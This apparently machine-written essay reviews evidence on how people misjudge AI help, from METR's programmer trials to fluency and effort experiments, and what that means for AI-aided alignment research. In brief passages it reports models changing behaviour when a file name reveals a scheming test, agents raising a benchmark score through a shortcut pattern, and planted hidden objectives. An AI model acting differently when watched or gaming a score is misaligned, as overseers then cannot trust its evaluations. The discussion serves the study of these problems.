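# Why researchers misjudge AI assistance, and what that means for trusting AI-aided alignment work

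## What it means to judge AI assistance well

People who use AI systems at work do not always judge accurately how much the systems help them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on average to complete tasks with AI than without it, but believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%. The tools have improved since then, and METR (2026), the research organisation behind the trial, thinks AI probably speeds programmers up more now than it did in early 2025.

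A mistake of this kind wastes some of a programmer's time. It could do more harm in AI safety research, because the researchers also use AI and have to decide which of its output to believe.

### Time taken, time saved and whether the work is right

The programmer in the example can hold three beliefs that are easy to confuse: how long the work took, how long it would have taken without AI, and whether the finished code is correct. Only the time taken can be observed directly, and new ways of working have made even that harder to measure. Some programmers in METR's follow-up trial struggled to report their hours because they would start an unrelated task while an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step jobs by itself) finished its part.

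The time a job would have taken without AI is a counterfactual. The programmer has to imagine it, because nobody can do the same task twice and be equally new to it both times. An experimenter can instead have programmers list many tasks, allow AI on a random half of them, and compare the average times with and without AI. The difference is the measured speedup. The felt speedup is how much faster a person believes AI made the work. In the example, the programmer feels a saving of 20%, but the job took 19% longer.

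The programmer could have made that error in two ways. They may have thought the 119-minute job took 80 minutes. Or they may have known it took 119 minutes but thought it would have taken about 149 without help, which is also a saving of 20%. Becker and colleagues had programmers report their own time on each task, so the second explanation seems more likely, though people can also misremember months of their own records.

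AI also changes what people choose to do, which makes its benefit harder to measure. METR (2026), reporting a survey of 349 technical workers, gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. If the dashboard takes two hours and would have taken twenty by hand, the gain is tenfold on the tasks the researcher now does. But there is no gain on the tasks the researcher would have done anyway, because without AI the researcher would never have built the dashboard. And if the dashboard matters little to the project, the gain in value is small. "Uplift", the factor by which AI raises a person's output, can refer to any of these quantities, so two people who quote different figures for it may not be disagreeing.

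Whether the code is correct is a separate question from how quickly it was written, and the trial offers only weak evidence about correctness. The programmers worked on projects with high standards, where another programmer typically reviewed each change, so the finding mostly concerns the time needed to reach an acceptable result. It does not show that the programmers mistook bad code for good.

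### Confidence in ten results

Ann reviews ten results from an AI system and is 90% confident that each is sound, but only seven are. Her confidence is too high on average, and it is no higher for the sound results than for the unsound ones. These two problems call for different remedies.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. Of the results that a well-calibrated reviewer gives 90% confidence, nine in ten are sound. Ann is poorly calibrated, since she is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Discrimination is the ability to tell right output from wrong, whatever one's average confidence. Ann's discrimination is no better than chance, because she gave the three flawed results the same confidence as the others.

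Ben reviews the same ten results and gives each a 70% chance of being sound. He is perfectly calibrated, since seven of them are sound, but he can't tell which three are flawed any better than Ann can. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a source that is right 60% of the time and a score of 60% on every answer. Carol gives 95% to the seven sound results and 60% to the three flawed ones.

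| Reviewer | Confidence in the seven sound results | Confidence in the three flawed results | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Carol | 95% | 60% | 0.215 | 1.0 |

The last two columns are based on measures that *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) applied to people's confidence in AI answers. Calibration error is the average gap between a group's mean confidence and its accuracy, where judgements are grouped by stated confidence and each group is weighted by its size. For Carol that is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.215. The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen sound result received more confidence than a randomly chosen flawed one. With ties counted as half, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

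Carol has the worst calibration error of the three, but she is clearly the reviewer to hire, because anyone who knows her record can learn to treat a confidence of 60% from her as a warning. Knowing Ann's record doesn't help in the same way, since subtracting 20 points from her confidence only makes it equivalent to Ben's.

Real reviewers fall somewhere between Ben and Carol, where weak discrimination means rejecting many correct answers to avoid the wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated an AI model that answers a quarter of its questions wrongly and has a well-calibrated confidence score with a discrimination of 0.71, a typical value for models judging their own factual answers. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model also had to withhold 52% of its correct ones. At a discrimination of 0.85 it still had to withhold about 28% of them, and the loss became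 negligible only from about 0.95. The simulation tested a model's confidence in its own answers, but a human reviewer with similar scores would face the same trade-off.

A reviewer's ability to discriminate between correct and incorrect work also appears to vary with the task. In *How to measure metacognition*, a review of how psychologists measure people's knowledge of their own accuracy, Fleming and Lau (2014) point out that the same person will seem to discriminate better on an easy task than on a hard one. They are writing about people judging their own answers, but if the point also holds for judging AI output, a good record of catching bugs in simple scripts is weak evidence that a reviewer will catch errors in a difficult argument.

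### Accepting and rejecting

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is observable behaviour. A reviewer may distrust a system and still have to use it. Overreliance means accepting wrong AI output, and underreliance means rejecting correct output.

Suppose all three reviewers accept any result they are at least 80% confident is sound. Ann accepts everything, including the three flawed results, so her false acceptance rate (the share of flawed results a reviewer accepts) is 100%. Ben rejects everything, including the seven good results. His false acceptance rate is zero, but he underrelies on the AI completely, even though he is perfectly calibrated. Carol accepts the seven good results and rejects the three flawed ones.

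The share of flawed results among those a reviewer accepts is a poor measure of overreliance, because it depends on the AI as much as on the reviewer. If the system improves until only one result in ten is flawed, the flawed share of Ann's accepted pile drops from 30% to 10%, but her false acceptance rate stays at 100% and she is no better at reviewing. Raees and Papangelis similarly point out that people who go along with a highly accurate system get good results while merely complying with it. Bad judgement can therefore go unnoticed when the tools are good, at least until they are given a problem they can't solve.

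Agreement is also a poor measure because a person who gives the same answer as the AI may have followed it or reached that answer independently. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that simple counts of accepted and rejected output do not distinguish these cases. Recording the person's answer before showing them the AI's helps, but only when the person could have produced an answer without the AI.

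Most experiments in this field used novices as participants, including 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis. Researchers who judge AI output in their own speciality might do much better, or they might be so used to being right that they check less. The error rates from these experiments may therefore not apply to them, although the definitions do.

### What alignment researchers do, and how they find out they were wrong

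Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and to find out whether they do. Much of their work is experimental. They have trained language models on insecure code and found that the models became misaligned well outside programming, and they have planted hidden objectives in models to see whether auditors could find them. Other work is argument and theory, such as formal definitions of agency, or the proposal to have two AI systems debate a question before a human judge who could not answer it alone.

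In AI-aided alignment work, AI can help at nearly every stage of the research. It can write the code for an experiment, analyse the data, survey the literature, develop a conceptual argument, prove a theorem or review somebody else's paper. Mistakes come to light much sooner in some of these tasks than in others.

Mistakes in experiment code are among the quickest to show up. A program with a typo usually won't run, and tests catch more mistakes. But code can run without errors and still ruin an experiment. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an AI agent that builds a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The test would run without an error message, but a model that sees the file name may work out that it is being tested and behave accordingly.

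Data analysis is similar. Rerunning the numbers exposes arithmetic mistakes, but not a badly chosen comparison or a conclusion that goes beyond the data. In a literature review, a reader can discover in a minute that a cited paper does not exist, but nothing in the review shows that the AI left out a relevant one. Proofs are easier to check than either. Mathematicians are fairly reliable at checking one another's work, and software can check a proof line by line if someone writes it in a formal language. Neither check establishes whether the theorem's assumptions hold for any AI system that people will actually build.

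Conceptual arguments are among the slowest kinds of work to check. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts fields by how people evaluate the work in them. In some fields, people check whether a number has gone up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, experiments and mathematics constrain the answer. In conceptual research, people can only reach a view by thinking and arguing, and they never see the answer. This category depends on how work can be checked, not on how abstract it is, so it excludes Einstein's relativity, whose predictions physicists could test. It includes philosophy, and Carlsmith doubts that human judgement alone is a strong check because philosophers persistently disagree.

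People who review others' work also get slow feedback on their judgments. A reviewer who accepts a flawed paper won't learn of the mistake until someone else finds the flaw, and one who wrongly rejects a paper may never learn of it.

Some alignment problems can be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked a team of AI agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and sent their predictions to a server, which returned a score for how much of the strong model's ability they had recovered. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents work on ten failures and scored their work on public benchmarks. A score gives quick feedback, but only on what it measures. On a set of mathematics problems, the agents in Wen and colleagues' study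 noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. Relying on that pattern raises the score but teaches nothing about supervising strong models. Wen and colleagues also say that most alignment research today has no such score.

Bowkis and colleagues mostly discuss unscored work of this kind. They call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success and fuzzy if reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Fuzziness alone is not a great obstacle, since people can reliably tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to define one. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgement of them is systematically wrong, and the history of science has many examples. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiment and then relativity forced them to give it up. That mistake did little harm, but developers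 who wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe may deploy it, and could then discover their error through a catastrophe. So alignment researchers study stand-ins, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how much these reveal about the system they care about.

It is debatable how much of the field this describes. Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is ordinary experimental science, and that it is unusually well placed because researchers can inspect and alter their subjects freely and repeat experiments at computer speed. Questions can also become testable over time, as have some ideas about deceptive AI that once rested only on argument. If a question is still untestable when a decision is due, researchers have little to go on except their own sense that the output is good.

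Good judgment in that sense is hard to measure where it matters most, because computing a false acceptance rate requires knowing which outputs are flawed. Speed is much easier to measure, and some experts have been badly wrong about how AI affected theirs. Errors about speed might tell us something about errors in trust, if whatever makes AI-assisted work feel fast also makes its output feel right. But a programmer can be very bad at estimating how long a job would have taken without AI and still be very good at spotting bugs.

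## Psychology experiments on ease, effort and confidence

People can't tell directly whether a belief is correct. Most psychologists who study metacognition, the knowledge people have of their own thinking, think people judge from indirect cues instead, such as how quickly an answer came to mind or how hard the work was. These cues are usually informative. For example, a student who remembers a date at once is more likely to be right than one who struggles to recall it. But a cue misleads when something changes it without affecting whether the belief is correct. A clearer typeface makes a statement easier to read but no more likely to be true.

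AI assistance changes several of these cues at once. A language model writes tidy prose whether or not the content is right, does much of the work, and produces an explanation for nearly any question. Most experiments on these cues are older than language models, and other researchers have failed to reproduce some of the best known.

### Text that is easy to read

Fluency is how easy something feels to read or process. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether it affects belief by asking 229 undergraduates to judge the truth of 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". Half the statements were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. They appeared on a white background, some in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students called the easier statements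 true more often than chance would predict, and the harder ones true about as often as chance. Print colour doesn't affect where a city is, so ease of reading must have affected their answers.

The effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement, which also makes it easier to process, shifts judgements by 0.49 standard deviations, according to a 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues. If two bell-shaped sets of ratings lie 0.13 standard deviations apart, a random rating from the higher set is higher than a random rating from the lower set about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. At 0.49 standard deviations, the figure is about 64%.

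AI output is easy to read because of its wording and organisation rather than clear print, so the colour experiment matters here only if different kinds of ease have similar effects. Alter and Oppenheimer argued that they do in a 2009 review, *Uniting the Tribes of Fluency to Form a Metacognitive Nation*. They brought together experiments on clear print, simple words, easily pronounced names and easily recalled examples, and concluded that ease of nearly any kind makes people more inclined to believe a claim, like it and feel confident about it.

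Some of that research has a doubtful record. In the best-known experiment on recall, from 1991, Schwarz and colleagues asked people for either six or twelve examples of their own assertiveness. Those asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those asked for six, apparently because the last few examples were so hard to think of. In Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a critic of the field mentions rumours that other researchers could not reproduce such effects and did not publish their failures. Rumours are poor evidence, but if these are true, the published studies overstate how reliable the effect is.

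In laboratory experiments, students also think they know material better when it seemed easy to process, even when their test scores are no better. Serra's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* questions whether this effect matters in real courses and whether the laboratory manipulations are realistic. A similar doubt applies to researchers who read AI output, because someone who spends an afternoon on an argument has much more information for judging it than a student who glances at a single sentence in an experiment.

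People may treat ease as a sign of truth because it usually has been one. *Reversing the Truth Effect* tested this in three experiments by reversing the relationship. After a learning phase in which easy statements tended to be false, participants judged easy statements to be less true. This distrust carried over from one kind of ease to another. People who had learned to distrust statements shown in high colour contrast also came to distrust statements that were easy because they had seen them before.

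Among human writers, clear prose probably goes with competence, since it is hard to write clearly about something one doesn't understand. A language model can write just as clearly when it is wrong, so clarity is a worse guide to the quality of AI text. Users could perhaps learn not to rely on it, but they would need feedback about which statements were true, and researchers who judge conceptual arguments seldom get any. A warning might partly substitute for feedback, although most people who use AI at work already expect some falsehoods. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I’ll Tell You is True*, found that repetition swayed people less when they expected falsehoods.

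If ease makes people credulous, making a task harder might make them more careful. Alter and colleagues (2007) reported four experiments in support of this idea. In one, a degraded font improved people's logical reasoning, and in another, people relied less on rules of thumb while they furrowed their brows. The most famous of the four used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball seems to cost ten cents, but it costs five.

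That experiment had 40 participants. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled it with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of 7,365 people according to Collins, in *The study that just won't die*. People took slightly longer with hard-to-read fonts but solved no more problems, whatever their cognitive ability. Making AI output unpleasant to read is therefore unlikely to make anyone a better reviewer. This result doesn't undermine the colour experiment, because Reber and Schwarz measured what people believed, not how well they reasoned.

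### Work that looks laborious

The effort heuristic is the habit of judging something's quality by how much work seems to have gone into it. In *The Effort Heuristic* (2004), Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues tested it with a poem, two paintings and some medieval armour. People who thought the poem had taken 18 hours to write rated it higher, and thought it was worth more money, than people who thought it had taken four.

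In the painting study, the experimenters told half the participants that *12 Lines* had taken the artist 4 hours and *Big Abstract* 26, and told the other half the opposite. Each group tended to prefer the painting that had supposedly taken longer. Participants who called themselves art experts relied on effort as much as the novices did. In the armour study, people thought more highly of a piece when they believed the blacksmith had needed 110 hours rather than 15, and the difference was larger when the photograph of the piece was blurry.

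The blurry photograph is the most relevant result for AI-aided research. It suggests that people use effort to judge quality when they can't see quality directly, as when a reviewer reads an argument that nobody can test. But it also has the least support. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated only the poem and painting studies. They reproduced the painting result but not the poem result, and a revised version of the poem study gave mixed results. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists no other attempt.

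People don't always take effort as a good sign, either. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) reminded some participants that good art takes effort and others that it takes talent. What participants inferred from effort depended on which idea they had in mind. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, undergraduates rated the creativity of 20 everyday drawings, and rated a drawing lower when told it had taken a lot of effort. Perhaps they took effort on an ordinary drawing as a sign that the person couldn't draw.

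The heuristic could therefore push judgements of AI output in either direction. A reader who knows that a system wrote a report in thirty seconds may think less of it, and so reject good work. But a forty-page report with tables and appendices used to take someone weeks to write, so a reader may overrate one that an AI produced quickly.

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) tested whether people mark down writing that carries an AI label. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two stories of about 200 words, and each participant read one, shown with a human author's name, Claude's name or no name. Of 300 participants, 254 passed the checks on whether they remembered the label and had understood the story. On average, people guessed that the writing had taken 148 minutes when it was supposedly by the human and 6 minutes when it was labelled as Claude's (these are geometric means, which stop a few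 huge guesses from dominating).

On a seven-point scale combining creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, the stories scored 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. These differences are small enough that chance could easily explain them. If readers judged stories mainly by effort, a 23-fold drop in apparent effort should have lowered the scores noticeably. The study could still have missed a small effect, because it had too few participants to detect anything smaller than a medium one.

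Within the AI-labelled group, people who guessed a longer writing time enjoyed the story more, with a correlation of 0.37. The effort heuristic predicts this, but people who liked the story may have assumed it took longer. Todasco and Cesare want future experiments to vary apparent effort directly, which would separate the two explanations.

The near-zero average also doesn't show how much the readers differed. Those with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend a story labelled as human-written than one labelled as AI-written, and the difference disappeared among those who liked AI. If researchers differ in the same way, a laboratory's average could look fine even though some of its people reject too much AI work.

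Readers who were not told who wrote the AI-generated story guessed that it had taken 75 minutes to write. So AI prose can seem to have taken a lot of effort when readers don't know its source. This matters less for a researcher reading output from their own AI agent than for one reviewing a paper of unknown origin.

The AI label has a larger effect in experiments on other material. In *Where does the bias begin?*, viewers marked down AI-labelled art by 0.45 points when they considered it deliberately and by only 0.11 when they responded automatically. The penalty for art therefore seems to come from thinking about what the label means. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested factual text on a representative sample of British adults, and the half who saw an AI label on an article rated it as less accurate than the others did. Earlier studies had conflicting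 results on this, possibly because they relied on volunteers from opt-in panels. Readers may also distrust an AI-labelled article for reasons unrelated to effort, such as knowing that AI sometimes makes things up.

These experiments all varied the label but not the length, so they test only whether the heuristic produces too little trust. The evidence that it produces too much comes from experiments on confidence in AI answers. Steyvers and colleagues, for instance, found that longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

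### Explanations close at hand

Researchers can also misjudge how well they understand a piece of work. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (Rozenblit and Keil, 2002), people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, locks and flush toilets. They then wrote out, step by step, how a device works, answered a pointed question about the mechanism, and rated their understanding again, this time lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

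People judged their knowledge of film plots and of procedures such as baking much more accurately, so general overconfidence does not explain the result well. Mechanisms differ in that people can often see the parts while using them. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people mistake what they could work out with the object in front of them for what they already know.

Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, tested whether people similarly confuse what they know with what they can look up. They ran nine experiments with at least 302 participants in each, according to the University of Florida's *Google this* (2015). Some participants searched the internet for explanations and others did not. All then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects, and those who had searched rated themselves higher. The difference remained when both groups spent the same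 time and read the same content, and even when the search turned up nothing useful.

To check whether searchers were counting the internet as part of what they knew, Fisher and colleagues asked participants how active their brains would be while answering the unrelated questions, with more activity representing better explanations. Searchers expected more activity, which suggests that they meant the knowledge in their heads.

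*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) reproduced the basic finding in four further experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. This makes the effect one of the better supported in this area, but its implications for AI are unclear. A chatbot gives the user a finished explanation and leaves little searching to do, so it may weaken the effect if the act of searching is the cause, or strengthen it if the cause is easy access to answers.

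*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), by a philosopher, argues that scientists are not immune to these illusions, because a sense of understanding often doesn't match actual understanding. Scientists might still be less prone to them than the people in the experiments, since explaining things is their job. Messeri and Crockett (2024) apply the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research*, warning that scientists who rely on AI may think they understand a phenomenon better than they do. These scientists may also believe that they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit AI tools, or that an AI system has no standpoint when it reflects its training data and its makers.

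Both works offer arguments but no new experiments on scientists. One reason to doubt the arguments is that scientists, like the participants in Rozenblit and Keil's study, often have to explain what they think they understand. Writing a methods section, answering a referee or explaining the result to a colleague can expose a gap in their understanding. But when AI drafts the methods section and the reply to the referee, the scientist loses some of these chances to notice a gap.

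### How long the work seemed to take

The experiments so far concern what people believe about a piece of work, so they don't explain why the programmers in Becker and colleagues' trial felt faster with AI when they were slower. One possible explanation is that AI makes work easier, and easier work seems shorter afterwards. Research on time perception only partly supports this.

Block, Hancock and Zakay (2010), in *How cognitive load affects duration judgments*, analysed 117 experiments on mental load, meaning how much attention and memory a task demands. They used the ratio of judged time to actual time, so a ratio of 0.8 means an hour seemed like 48 minutes. A heavier load lowered the ratio when people knew in advance that they would have to judge the time, and raised it when they did not.

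Block and colleagues attribute the difference to attention and memory. A person keeping track of time has to attend to it, and a demanding task leaves less attention for that, so some of the time goes unnoticed. A person who isn't keeping track has to reconstruct the duration from memory, and a period with more changes and more to remember seems longer.

If AI makes a programming task less demanding, programmers who keep track of time as they work have more attention to spare for it, so the task should seem longer. The task should seem shorter to programmers who think about time only afterwards, because they have less to remember, so only they would feel a speedup for this reason. This explanation may still apply to Becker and colleagues' programmers, even though they knew that they had to report their hours. Hart, Warren and Edwards (2025) argue in *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting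 hours spread over multiple days* that people probably rely on memory for tasks of several hours, even when they know they will be asked how long the work took.

The opposite effects of load are also uncertain. *Cognitive effects on experienced duration and speed of time* tested the same people on both kinds of judgement and did not reproduce the pattern. Instead, the results depended on the length of the interval. Remembered times were shorter than tracked times for 45-second sequences and longer for 90-second sequences. If doubling the interval can reverse a result, it is risky to extend such results to an afternoon of programming.

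The errors in these experiments may also be too small to explain the speedup that Becker and colleagues' programmers felt. *Prospective and retrospective duration judgments* (Block and Zakay, 1997) found across 20 experiments that people give longer estimates when they know in advance that they will be asked how long a task took. Their estimates were 16% longer on average, and 23% longer among the video gamers in *An Ecological Approach to Prospective and Retrospective Timing of Long Durations*. A 23% gap means that people who didn't know, and so had to rely on memory, gave estimates about 19% shorter than those who did. For memory alone to explain their felt speedup, the programmers would have to have remembered the AI-aided work as 33% shorter than it was.

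The programmers could instead have misremembered how long work takes without AI. Hart and colleagues recorded the keystrokes of 33 students in an introductory programming course and asked them after each assignment how many hours they had spent. Across 105 submissions, the students reported a median of 1.45 hours for every hour they had worked, and they overestimated 78% of the time. Most had said beforehand that they could remember how long they spent on assignments. Students with higher marks were more accurate.

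If a programmer makes the same error about unaided work but times AI-aided work correctly, they will remember a job that took 100 minutes by hand as taking 145. The same job at 119 minutes with AI then looks like a saving of 18%, close to the 20% that Becker and colleagues' programmers reported. Misremembering unaided work could therefore be enough to produce the whole illusion. It is unclear whether experienced programmers make such an error, because the students were beginners and some may have counted short breaks as work. Hart and colleagues cite time-diary studies in which people overestimated their working hours by only 5% to 10%, and a study of about 24,500 people who tended to underestimate intervals of between 15 and 90 minutes.

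Judging how fast time seemed to pass is different from judging how long something took. According to *Physical Time Within Human Time*, a person in a waiting room may feel time dragging and still underestimate the wait afterwards. Similarly, a programmer who feels that an afternoon of working with AI flew by may still have judged its length correctly.

Remembered duration is therefore only a proposed explanation for why people feel faster with AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), people found simple tasks less effortful with AI. They also predicted that it would save them 55.7 seconds on average, when it saved 7.5, but the 55.7 was a prediction, not a memory of how long the tasks took. A direct test would have people do comparable tasks with and without AI, measure the mental load of each, and have them estimate afterwards how long each took. Having them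 also rate how sure they were that the result was correct could show whether low effort makes work seem both quick and right. The experiments on truth and on time have studied those judgements separately, so the link between felt speed and misplaced trust is a guess for now.

| Cue | Judgement affected | Expected direction of error | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text is easy to read | Whether a claim is true | Too much trust in fluent text | Small effect of print colour; learning can reverse it |
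| Text is hard to read | How carefully people reason | None | Strong evidence against a benefit, from 17 pooled studies |
| Work looks laborious | Quality | Too much trust in long, detailed output | Mixed replications; other beliefs can reverse the effect |
| Work carries an AI label | Quality and accuracy | Too little trust in good output | No clear effect on fiction; lower ratings for art and for the accuracy of an article |
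| Explanations are easy to look up | One's own understanding | Too much confidence | Fairly strong for internet search; indirect for AI |
| Work demands little mental effort | Remembered duration | AI-aided work seems shorter than it was | Large meta-analysis but a failed replication; untested as a cause of felt speedup |
| Memory of past unaided work | Time the job would have taken without AI | Saving seems larger than it was | One small study of beginners; other studies found smaller or opposite errors |

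## Timed experiments on how much time AI saves

The programmers in Becker and colleagues' trial recorded how long each task took, but they still believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The details of the trial partly explain this mistake. Later experiments have found that AI saved time, and people in an earlier experiment may have underestimated how much AI helped them.

### METR's trial of early 2025

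Between February and June 2025, Becker and colleagues paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on open-source software projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The programmers had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each programmer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the programmer could use AI on each job. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

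The programmers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. Among the tasks with usable screen recordings, they used no AI on 16% of those where it was allowed, and used AI on 3 of the 54 where it was forbidden. The trial therefore measured the effect of having access to AI, which is slightly different from the effect of using it.

Becker and colleagues define that effect as

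S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so S is −0.5 if AI halves the time and +1 if it doubles it. The raw averages give S = 0.34. By chance, though, the AI tasks were somewhat bigger. The programmers had forecast an average of 116 minutes of unaided work for them, and 106 minutes for the others. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

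where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the forecast of the unaided time, and ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. S is then e^β − 1. It came to 0.19, a slowdown of 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had saved them 20%. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered them money for accuracy. The economists predicted a saving of 39% and the machine-learning experts 38%.

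The programmers reported their own task times, and Becker and colleagues checked these reports against screen recordings. On the tasks they could compare, the slowdown was 24% according to the reports and 25% according to the length of the recordings. The programmers' forecasts had a correlation with actual times of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. So the programmers knew roughly which tasks would be long, and they recorded accurately how long each one took. But they misjudged the difference in time between tasks with AI and tasks without it, which they estimated only once, as a single figure at the end of the study.

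Sixteen people is a small sample. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed the public data with a method meant for small groups and got an interval from 0.2% less time to 41.6% more. This interval barely includes zero, so the evidence for a slowdown is borderline. The evidence for the misjudgement is stronger, because a 20% saving is far outside both intervals.

Lijo also points out that the size of the slowdown depends on whether it is measured on a typical task or in total hours. The equation uses logarithms, so it estimates the proportional change on a typical task, which was 19%. AI increased total hours by 24%. The second figure is higher because task times varied more with AI, and a few very long tasks add a lot to the total. The unexplained variation had a standard deviation of 0.66 on the log scale with AI and 0.60 without it. If the logged times follow a bell curve, that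 difference multiplies the ratio of average times by e^((0.66² − 0.60²)/2), or about 1.039. The slowdown before rounding was 18.8%, and 1.188 × 1.039 is about 1.23, a 23% increase in average time.

This variation may explain why experience didn't correct the programmers' guesses. The average participant did eight or nine tasks with AI and about seven without. By a rough calculation from the spread Lijo reports, one programmer's own comparison would have a standard error of about 0.32 on the log scale, nearly twice the effect of 0.17. Even a programmer who kept careful records could not have learned much from so few tasks. If AI had slowed every programmer by exactly 19%, about three in ten would still have seen a saving in their own records. In the trial, a quarter of them were faster with AI. But noise doesn't explain why the guesses leaned towards a saving, which probably reflects what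 the programmers already believed.

No one can tell which tasks AI helped with, because the programmers did each task only once. Lijo calculates that the data are consistent with AI having saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

The programmers were poor at estimating how much AI would affect their time, but they had some ability to tell which tasks it would help with and which it would slow down. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time, and the less they expected it to save, the more it slowed them.

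Becker and colleagues also labelled what the programmers were doing in 84 hours of usable recordings, in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle a little more often.

Becker and colleagues found some evidence for five of 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. The programmers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The projects were large and complicated. The AI was unreliable, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Good changes often depended on things about the project that nobody had written down, and one programmer said the AI often behaved like a new contributor. Finally, overoptimism about the AI may have led the programmers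 to overuse it, since they were always free to work without it and could have stopped using it if they had noticed a slowdown.

This evidence is only suggestive, as Becker and colleagues say, because the study tested 21 explanations on only 16 people. One person's data can change a result, as happened with the evidence on practice. At first, only one programmer was known to have more than 50 hours of experience in Cursor. That programmer seemed to be faster with AI, which hinted that the others needed more practice. After publication, a second programmer reported over 100 hours of experience, and AI had slowed that one down. Including both reduces the apparent saving for experienced users from about 25% to about zero.

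### Programmers who won't work without AI

The slowdown measured in 2025 is now out of date. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers (ten of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust its results. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so both intervals include zero.

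The problem is that the experiment missed some programmers and some tasks. More programmers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR (2026) had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

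Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI reduces the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the programmer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up to the trial, the measured saving is zero. Random assignment can't fix this, because it applies only to the tasks that people submit.

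Some programmers were also less likely to finish a task if the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they mostly abandoned the long tasks, the average time without AI would be too short, which would again understate the time AI saved. Some reported times were unreliable because programmers worked on other things while an agent ran.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound. This assumes that the programmers and tasks with the highest expected savings also had the highest actual savings. Programmers in METR's first trial were wrong mainly about the overall level of savings. They were better at ranking tasks, which is all the assumption requires. So the missing tasks probably were ones where AI saves more than average, though an estimate of eighteen hours saved in twenty may be as inflated as the forecasts in the first trial.

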